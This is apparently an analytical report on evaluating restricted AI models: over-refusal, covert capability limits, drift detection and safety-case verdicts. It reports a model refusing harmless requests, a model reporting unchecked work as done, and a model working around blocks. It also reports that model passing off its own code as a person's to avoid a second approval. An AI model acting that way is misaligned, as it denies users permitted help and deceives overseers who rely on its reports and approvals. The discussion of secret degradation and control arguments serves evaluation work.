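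When judging fitness, it makes most sense to score what the user receives. If a fallback model's answer meets the minimum standard, the system should get credit for the task. If the organisation's own software connects to Fable 5 without a fallback, each blocked request is a failure because the user receives no answer. The evaluator should still record which model finished each task. A system that passes only because of its fallback depends on a model that the developer may replace, and the organisation may be paying the stronger model's price for the weaker model's work.

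Evaluators have to check which model produced each answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log entry and not in the answer. An evaluator who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

A block partway through a task can also waste the work already done. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that, on most of its biology tests, the majority of refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after it had run four commands. LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback to keep that progress. A score that records only success or failure would not show the time lost, which matters in a role with deadlines.

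### Measuring over-refusal

Anthropic's June system card gives Fable 5 an over-refusal rate on harmless requests about sensitive subjects of 0.01% through the API with no system prompt, and 0.49% on Claude.ai. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the system switched to the weaker model when asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch. It answered the same question normally soon afterwards.

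Both can be true, because Anthropic defined over-refusal as the share of harmless requests that the model "declined to engage with". The classifiers and the switching mechanism were on during the test. A reply from Opus 4.8 engages with the request, so it wouldn't count as a refusal under that definition, although Anthropic didn't specify in the card how it scored such replies.

Mythos 5, the same model without the filter, had a rate of 0.03%, compared with 0.01% with the filter on, so the filter didn't raise the rate. This suggests that either Anthropic counted fallback answers as answers or the test contained very few requests that the filter would flag. Either way, the 0.01% is weak evidence of how often people lose access to the stronger model.

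Anthropic reported a more relevant figure in its launch post, where it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this isn't directly comparable with the 0.01%. If each request independently had a 0.5% chance of triggering a fallback, about 5% of ten-request sessions would include at least one, as would about 39% of jobs that take 100 requests.

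An average over all sessions also mixes people who never touch the restricted subjects with people who work on them all day, so an organisation can't use the 5% average to predict what its own staff will experience. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before launch, about 8% of tasks in its index triggered a fallback, mostly science questions. Vals AI found that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. An organisation should run a sample of its staff's real requests and count the refusals and fallbacks for each task in the role.

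An improvement can also help some users and not others. In August, Anthropic reported that a new biology classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The change mostly helps students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so a virologist might have noticed no change. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

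### Predicting fitness for untested tasks

No organisation can test every task that a role might involve, so it would help to predict results on untested tasks from results on tested ones. ADeLe (annotated demand levels) is a method designed to do this. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced it, and the study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School.

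ADeLe rates each task on 18 scales, including attention, reasoning, knowledge and how unusual the task is. Ratings run from 0, for almost no demand, to 5 or more. The first version includes 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Evaluators run a model on rated tasks to build an ability profile, which records how well the model performs as each demand increases. A separate program, called an assessor, then uses a new task's ratings to predict whether the model will succeed. The researchers report that it predicts well even for kinds of task not used to build it.

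Profiling a model's abilities should be useful when a restriction has weakened the model itself, for example through unlearning that damaged related skills. The evaluator would build a new profile for the restricted model and look for tasks in the role that now demand more than it can do.

The profile can't predict what a filter will flag, since a filter can flag even "What is protein?", which must be close to the bottom of every scale. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* argues for measuring propensities as well as capabilities, and predicting fitness similarly requires the chance that the filter flags the task. Suppose the profile predicts a 95% success rate for the main model, but the filter flags 40% of such tasks and the fallback succeeds at 60% of those. The system would succeed 81% of the time, or 57% with no fallback.

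Campbell and colleagues' results suggest that refusals are partly predictable. They trained a program to predict refusals from a numerical representation of each request's meaning. Given one request that a model had refused and one that it had answered, the program would rank the refused one as more likely to be refused about 83% of the time. A program that used only whether the request contained attack-related words or mentioned authorisation would do so 57% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

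Neither study tested the two kinds of prediction together, so combining them is only a plausible idea. Combined predictions would at least help an evaluator decide which untested tasks to try first. Predictions of this quality aren't enough for a disqualifying task, which the evaluator should test directly.

### Keep, narrow, review or replace

If the system meets the minimum on every disqualifying task and its other losses are within their margins, the organisation can keep it as it is. If the results are inconclusive, as with the 400 tasks above, the organisation can run more tests but shouldn't treat the system as fit in the meantime.

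If a restriction impairs only a few tasks, the organisation can stop using the system for those tasks and keep it for the rest. The company could keep its assistant for writing programs and documentation and use another tool to find out-of-date software. This works only if staff know which tasks have moved and the remaining work doesn't depend on those tasks. For example, an assistant that fixes bugs might still need to know which computers run the faulty version.

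It is worth asking the developer to lift the restriction before giving up a task. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a later version, flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8 in most apps and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, but security teams and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards. An organisation that gets them needs to test again because the system has changed.

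Human review suits tasks where failures are visible and there is time to correct them. A person could take over the requests the system refuses and check the fallback's answers. At a refusal rate of 12.2%, a team making 1,000 requests a month would have about 122 refused requests to handle. If refusals are concentrated in tasks that need the scarcest experts, the system may save less time than it seems to.

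Review helps less in an emergency. Bianco describes a break-in that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated in July 2026. The company's usual cloud model refused to help with the forensic work, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run itself. The switch delayed its response, and Bianco doubts that most organisations could have switched models at short notice. He recommends monitoring refusal rates and having another model ready.

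A replacement can have restrictions of its own. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 passes cybersecurity requests to a weaker model less often than Fable 5 does, so it might suit a security team better even where Fable 5 is the stronger model. The organisation still has to test any replacement on the whole task list, because a model that never refuses to analyse malware may analyse it badly.

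## How is a decline noticed when nobody announces it?

An organisation that tests a system and then keeps using it is relying on the system to stay the same. But the provider may weaken it without telling anyone, a fault may spoil some of its answers, or the work may change until the system no longer suits it. Users then get more bad answers, but because every system gives some, it can take them weeks to be sure that anything has changed.

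### The hidden limit in Fable 5

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes a passage from the first edition of the 319-page system card that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The passage concerns requests for help with developing frontier AI models, such as building training infrastructure or designing the chips they run on. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and users would not be told. Users do see a notice when a cybersecurity or biology request goes to a weaker model.

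Anthropic said it might alter the user's prompt, apply steering vectors (which push the model's activations in a chosen direction), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of parameters. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Those small percentages imply a large effect on a few customers. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would have weakened the responses to about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send far more traffic than average, which would make the share smaller, but the limit could still have affected much of their work on the restricted subject.

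Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company apologised the next day for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limit visible. Flagged requests would now go to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice, and programmers who connect their own software would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. The restriction remained, though Willison would have preferred the company to drop it.

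### Anthropic's reasons and the critics'

Anthropic gave separate reasons for having a limit and for hiding it. In the system card, the company says it worries about speeding up AI development, and especially about helping other developers build dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it is unsure how severe these risks are. Its terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit also works against people who ignore the terms. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson also cited national security, saying the company doesn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their AI chips.

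Anthropic hid the limit so that it could release it sooner, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, so the company could release it quickly with very few false positives.

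Weakening answers without telling the user makes sense as engineering, since someone who sees every block can keep rewording a request until one gets through. But that reasoning leaves out how much worse a false positive is for the user when it is hidden. A researcher who sees a wrongful block can complain or switch to another model. If the answer is quietly weakened instead, the researcher may build on it, and Anthropic is unlikely to hear about the mistake.

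Some critics objected to the limit itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, quoted by Goldman, argued that Anthropic, the leading laboratory, was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else. As a result, he argued, the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect, quoted by Futurism, said it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research.

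*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* acknowledges that Anthropic's card gave a narrower target than AI research in general. But the boundary may be hard to draw. Ready observes in *Claude Fable5 is allowed to sabotage your app if you're a competitor* that ordinary software companies now fine-tune and host small language models, which only AI laboratories used to do.

The objection to secrecy is stronger, because it applies even if the limit was justified. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* takes this position, saying that Anthropic's reasons for refusing to help rivals were fully legitimate but that its initial approach was a serious mistake. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, asks why AI development didn't get a visible classifier like the other restricted subjects. He says he can't trust the model for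 his own work.

The secrecy also conflicted with Anthropic's own rules for the model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* quotes Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave. The constitution tells Claude to help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". By secretly restricting the model from outside, Anthropic would have produced much the same result as sandbagging, whatever the model had learned in training.

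### What a hidden limit does to outside tests

Ready notes that a programmer who gets bad advice from a secretly limited model can't tell whether the model was confused, the problem has no solution, or the limit was active. Outside evaluators have the same difficulty because they can't switch off a limit they can't see.

When a restriction affects only some tasks, the overall score mixes full-strength and weakened answers. If the evaluator can see when the system falls back to another model, they can count the affected tasks and score the two groups separately. Anthropic reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming work, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone and 88.0% for Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without the filters that trigger the fallback. The fallbacks probably explain much of the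 gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

When a limit is hidden, the evaluator knows only the observed score. A score of 20% could mean that the model succeeds at 20% of tasks throughout, or that it succeeds at 25% of unaffected tasks and none of the fifth that the limit affects. Outsiders had trouble separating the two groups of tasks even when fallbacks to another model were visible. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over. The evaluators had to find these switches in a log, which they would not have had with a hidden limit.

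The limit would hardly have affected a general benchmark. At 0.03% of traffic, it would have weakened about three answers in 10,000. But every task in a benchmark on building training infrastructure might have triggered it, and evaluators would have concluded that the model lacked the skill. That would have been a serious error, because some evaluators test this skill to judge how close AI is to automating its own development.

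An outsider could look for such a limit by comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 did better on most engineering tasks but worse on AI development tasks, a hidden limit would be a plausible explanation. A milder limit that left Fable 5 slightly ahead on those tasks would go unnoticed. Early prototypes of the limit might have been easier to detect, because Anthropic found that they caused repeated reasoning failures.

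### Faults that Anthropic's own tests missed

A provider can also lower quality by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults from August and September 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three spring 2026 changes to its programming tool and related products.

| Began | What went wrong | Models affected | Fix or reversal began |
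|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| 25 August 2025 | Misconfigured servers sometimes produced stray characters or obvious errors in code | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Late August 2025 | A software fault sometimes discarded the most probable next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly others | 4 September |
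| 4 March 2026 | The tool's default reasoning effort dropped from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 7 April |
| 26 March 2026 | The tool kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 10 April |
| 16 April 2026 | A new instruction limited the length of answers | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 20 April |

The first fault initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if all those requests had failed, a benchmark score of 80% would have dropped by less than one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, an evaluator would need about 62,000 independent attempts before the fault and as many after it. The real drop was probably smaller, because Anthropic found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result can miss those mistakes.

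Some users were affected much more than average. A routine change on 29 August sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were sent to the wrong place. If a user's request went to the wrong server, the next one was likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server, while others saw nothing wrong.

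Anthropic received complaints from early August but couldn't at first tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback. The faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. A test on a separate, correctly configured server can't detect that customers' requests are going to the wrong server.

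In 2026 the problems were in the software around the model, and Anthropic says customers who connected directly to the model were unaffected. An evaluator who tested the model directly would therefore have found nothing wrong, even though people using the programming tool had a worse system.

Ordinary tests were unlikely to trigger the fault that deleted reasoning, because it began only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and benchmarks usually run each task without such a break. Once it began, it continued for the rest of the session. Anthropic did not catch it in code reviews, automated tests or use by its own staff, partly because an unrelated change hid it in most sessions.

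Anthropic tested the instruction about length for several weeks and saw no decline. After users complained, it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the tool's instructions and to have more of its staff use the public version.

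Anthropic had lowered the reasoning effort deliberately and explained the change in a message inside the tool. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results on most tasks but much faster answers. In the same post, the company wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Less than two months later, the first Fable 5 system card described a way to degrade a model intentionally. Customers who need to know about changes can't rely on such assurances alone.

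### How outsiders test for change

The simplest method is to rerun a fixed set of tasks on a schedule. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper also mentions Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), who ran different versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Such comparisons take thousands of queries. The ChatGPT study also wasn't a test for secret changes, because the versions were openly different.

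Another method compares the answers themselves without marking them right or wrong. If P is the distribution of a service's answers at one time and Q the distribution later, the evaluator tests

H₀: P = Q

and reports a change if the two samples differ too much for chance to explain. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to text collected at different times. This test takes a number that can be calculated for every text, such as average sentence length, and finds the largest gap between its cumulative distributions in the two samples. The paper reports that the method can also detect subtle prompt injection attacks, where somebody slips instructions into the model's input. It suggests that developers could share the cost by running common "observatories".

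*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines "no change" as identical model parameters. By that definition, nothing changed when Anthropic told its programming tool to write shorter answers, although the answers got worse. A business that depends on the whole system should instead test whether the distribution of answers has changed, using the same product that its staff use.

Outsiders can also check whether a provider is serving the model it sells. If anyone can download the model, the evaluator can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the provider's, using the same kind of test. Fingerprinting methods instead use special questions to identify which of several known models is answering, but some deliberately ignore small changes. A provider could supply a mathematical proof that a certain model produced an answer, but Chauvin and colleagues report that one such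 method takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. A faster method also needs the provider's cooperation.

### Logprob tracking

Chauvin and colleagues propose a cheaper test. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones, called logprobs. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, because identical requests may run on different hardware or alongside different traffic. The test therefore compares averages:

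1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" several times, each time asking for a single token and the list of logprobs.
2. Do the same again later.
3. Average each token's logprob in the earlier responses and in the later ones. If a response's list leaves out a token, use the lowest logprob on that list.
4. Calculate S, the average absolute difference between the earlier and later averages across all the tokens.
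5. Pool all the responses, split them at random into two equal groups many times, and recalculate S for each split. If fewer than, say, 5% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the real one, conclude that the service has changed.

To test the method, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models, which had 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, by fine-tuning them, adding noise or removing parameters. They compared the method with two others, using ten samples per prompt from each version. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

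| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Comparing 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so logprob tracking's main advantage over the algebra questions is its lower cost. But it was also much more sensitive to some changes. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's parameters, whereas the algebra questions needed about 6% and the comparison of answers about half. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning that makes very small changes to a model. Anthropic listed parameter-efficient fine-tuning among the kinds of method for its hidden limit.

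The researchers then monitored 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. With hourly checks, a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time would produce about 438 false alarms a year for each service. They therefore flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This gave 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models that anyone can download. Of the providers they asked, Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. The AUC of 0.915 comes from the laboratory experiment, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of these alarms.

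The method relies on logprobs, and only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through a popular gateway return them. Anthropic wasn't among the ten providers monitored. Its prompt, "x", has nothing to do with AI development, so it wouldn't trigger a limit that applies only to that subject. An evaluator looking for such a limit has to use prompts about the restricted subject.

Rare faults are also easy to miss. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a day's 24 samples have about an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and one odd response would barely move the average. A dishonest provider might recognise the test and send it the old answers, although Chauvin and colleagues think the risk to its reputation would discourage this.

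### A change is not always a loss

An evaluator can't tell from an alarm alone whether the system has got worse. In one case, Chauvin and colleagues found that a service returned different tokens with the same probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in how it turned the model's output into text. A provider might also have fixed a fault or improved the model. It makes sense to run the cheap test often and, after an alarm, to test the system on the tasks that matter to the organisation and check whether any loss is within the margin it set beforehand.

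Even a lower score on those tasks can reflect changed behaviour rather than lost capability. Suppose the coding assistant starts putting a sentence of explanation before each program. If the test software tries to run the whole answer, every program will fail, even though the programs are as good as before. The evaluator should read some of the failed answers, then repeat the test with the explanation removed. If the score recovers, the assistant still has the skill. The company's own software might also fail to run answers that include an explanation, but the company can fix that by instructing the assistant to give only the program.

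### When the work changes and the system doesn't

A system can become unable to do a task even if neither the model nor the software around it changes. Suppose the company replaces a third of its computers with machines that run another operating system. The assistant's programs for finding out-of-date software still work on the old machines but miss the new ones. Tracking logprobs doesn't reveal the problem because the model is the same. Rerunning last year's tasks produces the same scores as before because those tasks describe the network before the replacement.

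To notice this kind of decline, the company has to keep testing the assistant on recent work. Each month, it could pick 50 new requests at random and have someone check the results against the actual machines. If the assistant used to succeed 94% of the time, the company would expect about three failures a month. It could investigate whenever it found seven or more, which would cause a false alarm about once every three years.

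If the success rate fell to 80%, this check would have about a 90% chance of catching it in the first month. If it fell only to 90%, the chance would be about 23%, so a slow decline could go unnoticed for several months. The company could shorten the delay by checking more requests or adding up failures over several months. It should also look separately at requests involving the new machines.

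## How is a verdict recorded, and what reopens it?

The company's monthly check on its coding assistant only works if someone has written down the expected success rate and what to do if the rate falls below that. Verdicts about dangerous abilities need a similar record, because someone reading the verdict a year later can't tell whether it still holds without knowing what evidence supported it.

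### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

AI developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the tests they ran and their conclusions. Anthropic also writes risk reports, each of which covers all of its models and safeguards and estimates the overall risk. It doesn't write a new risk report for every model, but its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling the most severe risks, requires it to publish an analysis when a new model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed.

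A card can change after publication. Anthropic revised the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 twice that month. The second revision changed the summary's estimate of misalignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. Anyone who relies on a card should note which edition they read.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and a safety case should stay in use from the start of a system's development until its retirement. A system card mostly describes a model at release, so it doesn't cover the rest of the system's life unless the developer keeps adding to it.

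*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines the term "safety case" more narrowly for AI. The developer argues that its systems have less than a threshold probability, such as 0.1%, of causing a catastrophe during a fixed period called the deployment window. The developer needs a new assessment to extend the window.

### From claim to evidence

Clymer and colleagues distinguish several kinds of safety argument. In an inability argument, developers claim that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. In a control argument, they claim only that it couldn't do so with its safeguards in place, as Anthropic argues about Fable 5 and cyberattacks. Developers can also argue that a system is trustworthy, meaning that it could do harm but reliably won't, or defer to a trusted AI adviser's judgment that it is safe.

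Their standard inability argument has six claims:

1. Testers have worked out how people or the system itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted the system.
2. They have designed proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the dangerous steps, so that a system that fails them couldn't carry out those plans.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities.
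5. The system will keep failing throughout the deployment window, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The testers are good enough at finding routes to harm, compared with likely misusers and the system itself.

The evidence on elicitation and sandbagging is relevant to the third and fourth claims. The fifth claim is the most likely to become false after the developer signs off on the argument.

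*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked example for cyberattacks. At each step, the developer either splits a claim into parts or replaces it with something easier to measure, and records what else must be true for the step to work. The table follows one branch of the template.

| Step | Claim | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The developer will notice and respond to new kinds of attack |
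| Risk model | It can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure | The developer hasn't overlooked an easier route to serious harm |
| Proxy task | It can't raise the non-expert to an apprentice's level on a set of hacking puzzles | The puzzles and the pass mark reflect real attacks |
| Evaluation | The results stayed below the pass mark | The evaluators brought out the system's full ability |

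Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. For example, a developer that wants to release a product may choose puzzles that its system does badly on. A hostile state may have a private collection of software weaknesses that is better for fine-tuning than any data the evaluators have. Thresholds set well below the dangerous level partly protect against the second problem.

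The template requires two plans for what happens after release. The revision protocol describes how the developer will update the argument when circumstances change, and the emergency protocol describes how the developer will quickly take the system offline. Either plan can fail, because harm may happen faster than monitoring can detect it and developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the model's parameters, it can't recall the copies.

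The template treats each claim as simply true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could assign probabilities. A rough calculation would be

risk = P(argument fails) × P(catastrophe, given that it fails)

Suppose the argument has six independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. The chance that at least one is false is about 26%. If a failed argument led to catastrophe one time in a hundred, the risk would be 0.26%, well above the 0.1% threshold. If each claim were 99% likely, the risk would be 0.06%. In practice the claims aren't independent, and nobody has a good estimate of how often a failed argument would lead to catastrophe. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative threshold because they don't think anyone can yet measure such risks reliably.

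Clymer and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of safety by also testing easier versions of the dangerous task. If a system can do only the easiest version, a modest improvement in prompts or tools probably won't make it dangerous. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be near the border in biology, so it had little margin there.

### Mythos 5 and novel weapons

Anthropic calls its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons CB-2. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish, with the model doing work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 didn't cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

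An exercise with a beneficial aim provided the strongest single piece of evidence that it might. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and the other three were generalists. All six pairs had access to Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

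Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That reading is reasonable, but six teams is a small sample. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, so even that hypothesis doesn't strongly predict the result. And because every team had the model, the exercise can't show how the generalists would have ranked without it.

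Other evidence supported this conclusion. Expert testers called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have asked a specialist consultant to do. It was also better than earlier Claude models at predicting which altered shells of a harmless type of virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly.

But reviewers rarely saw an idea they considered new. The model tended to overcomplicate its designs, and it carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to develop catastrophic biological scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic gave the most weight to the model's weaknesses in open-ended invention and strategic judgement.

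Two of its supporting reasons are less convincing. Anthropic says that getting the best scientific work from a model takes expertise in both the science and the model. That is reassuring about amateurs, but CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which could hire both kinds of expert. Anthropic also mentions, alongside the model's weaknesses, that it couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work. But an inability verdict starts from the presumption that the system is capable, so missing evidence can't support it.

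The verdict also depends on the word "substitute". Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and materially improve their chances of success, and that it may already replace world-class experts in a few areas. The verdict "does not cross CB-2" leaves this out. Anthropic also gave Fable 5 new classifiers that block frontier biology research, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

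### Mythos 5 and Anthropic's research staff

The second verdict concerns automated AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress.

The main evidence against replacement was that Anthropic's staff had used Mythos 5 extensively and didn't think it came close. Anthropic also had Claude search 886 examples of everyday use for clear mistakes. In 41 of them, the model had stated a guess as fact. In 16, it had reported work as done or checked when it wasn't, and in 9 it had worked around a block instead of stopping. In one case, it tried to pass off its own code as a person's so the change would need one approval instead of two.

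These examples are good evidence that the model needs supervision. They are weaker evidence about whether it could replace human researchers, because humans make mistakes too and Anthropic gives no matching count for them. The threshold is also very high, since a model could do a large share of the research and still not replace the entire staff.

Anthropic used to rely on automated research tasks for this verdict, reasoning that a model couldn't speed up research much if it failed them. But Mythos 5 exceeds the top human thresholds on all but one task, which involves writing a compiler and on which it scored 85.3% against a threshold of 90%. The tests therefore no longer support the verdict, which now depends mostly on the judgement of people who work with the model.

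To check for acceleration, Anthropic looked at an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with overlapping margins of error. Both are above the earlier trend by a similar amount. Anthropic would expect the gap to widen if each model were speeding up work on the next, though one more model is weak evidence about a trend. Anthropic also relied on internal productivity measures that it has mostly not published, so outsiders can't check them.

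METR tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability. It judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

### Who decides

At Anthropic, subject experts write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. METR and other outside evaluators contribute, but Anthropic still judges its own product.

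Clymer and colleagues would have a regulator or industry committee decide. They also want independent experts to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, because safety cases can leave out important dangers without the assessors noticing. Both sides would then be heard, as in a trial. The inquiry into the crash of an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft, raised a similar concern. Anthropic's discussion of CB-2 lists the best evidence on each side, which helps critics, but Anthropic wrote both lists.

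### Verdicts carried over from another model

Anthropic didn't test every model directly against the research threshold. It had already concluded that Mythos Preview was below it, so it applied the same conclusion to Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were less capable. The reasoning is

ability of new model at task *t* ≤ ability of old model at task *t* < threshold

This saves a lot of work, but the first inequality has to be true of the task in question, and a model that is weaker overall can be better at one task. For example, Mythos 5 is generally more capable than Opus 4.7 but scored 0.77 on a long virology task where Opus 4.7 had scored 0.82. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 scored lower because it wrote shorter answers that skipped steps the marking scheme rewarded. Even so, an evaluator who used the Mythos 5 score as an upper limit for Opus 4.7 would have been wrong.

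An error in the first verdict also spreads to every verdict derived from it. In June, Anthropic found that one of its research tests had run on different types of processors, which affected all earlier results. After the fix, Mythos Preview's score rose from a 42-fold to a 61-fold speed-up. No verdict still depended on that test, but if one had, Anthropic would also have had to check the models whose verdicts were derived from it.

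Mythos 5 was more capable than any earlier Claude model, so Anthropic couldn't rely on a verdict about a stronger model and assessed it directly. A verdict about safeguards is harder to reuse than one about ability, because it depends on who can use the system. When Anthropic released the Mythos 5 model to the public as Fable 5, it had to consider that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions inside governments. Neither danger had applied to Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use.

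### When nobody can show inability

Anthropic has a lower threshold, CB-1, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident about whether a model reaches this threshold. It treats Mythos 5 as having this capability and would need compelling evidence to do otherwise. Its public models therefore have classifiers against this kind of misuse, and Anthropic pays people to find flaws and protects the models against theft.

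OpenAI did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's risk thresholds. According to the model's system card, this was a precaution, not a finding that the model had definitely reached that level.

Under a precautionary classification, nobody has to prove inability before the safeguards go on, but legitimate users lose access that they might safely have had. The classification can also leave open whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic notes that once it has safeguards that keep the risk low, it may analyse that question in less detail, because less depends on the answer. That makes sense while the safeguards work, but if somebody gets past them, the company then needs to know what the model can do.

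*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on a system's inability to cause serious harm, and that developers would need other arguments once systems became dangerous enough. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) expects control arguments to fail eventually too, because testers can no longer be sure they have found a system's best attack as its abilities approach those of human experts.

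### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on the strength of a control argument, and within three days the US government had acted against it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
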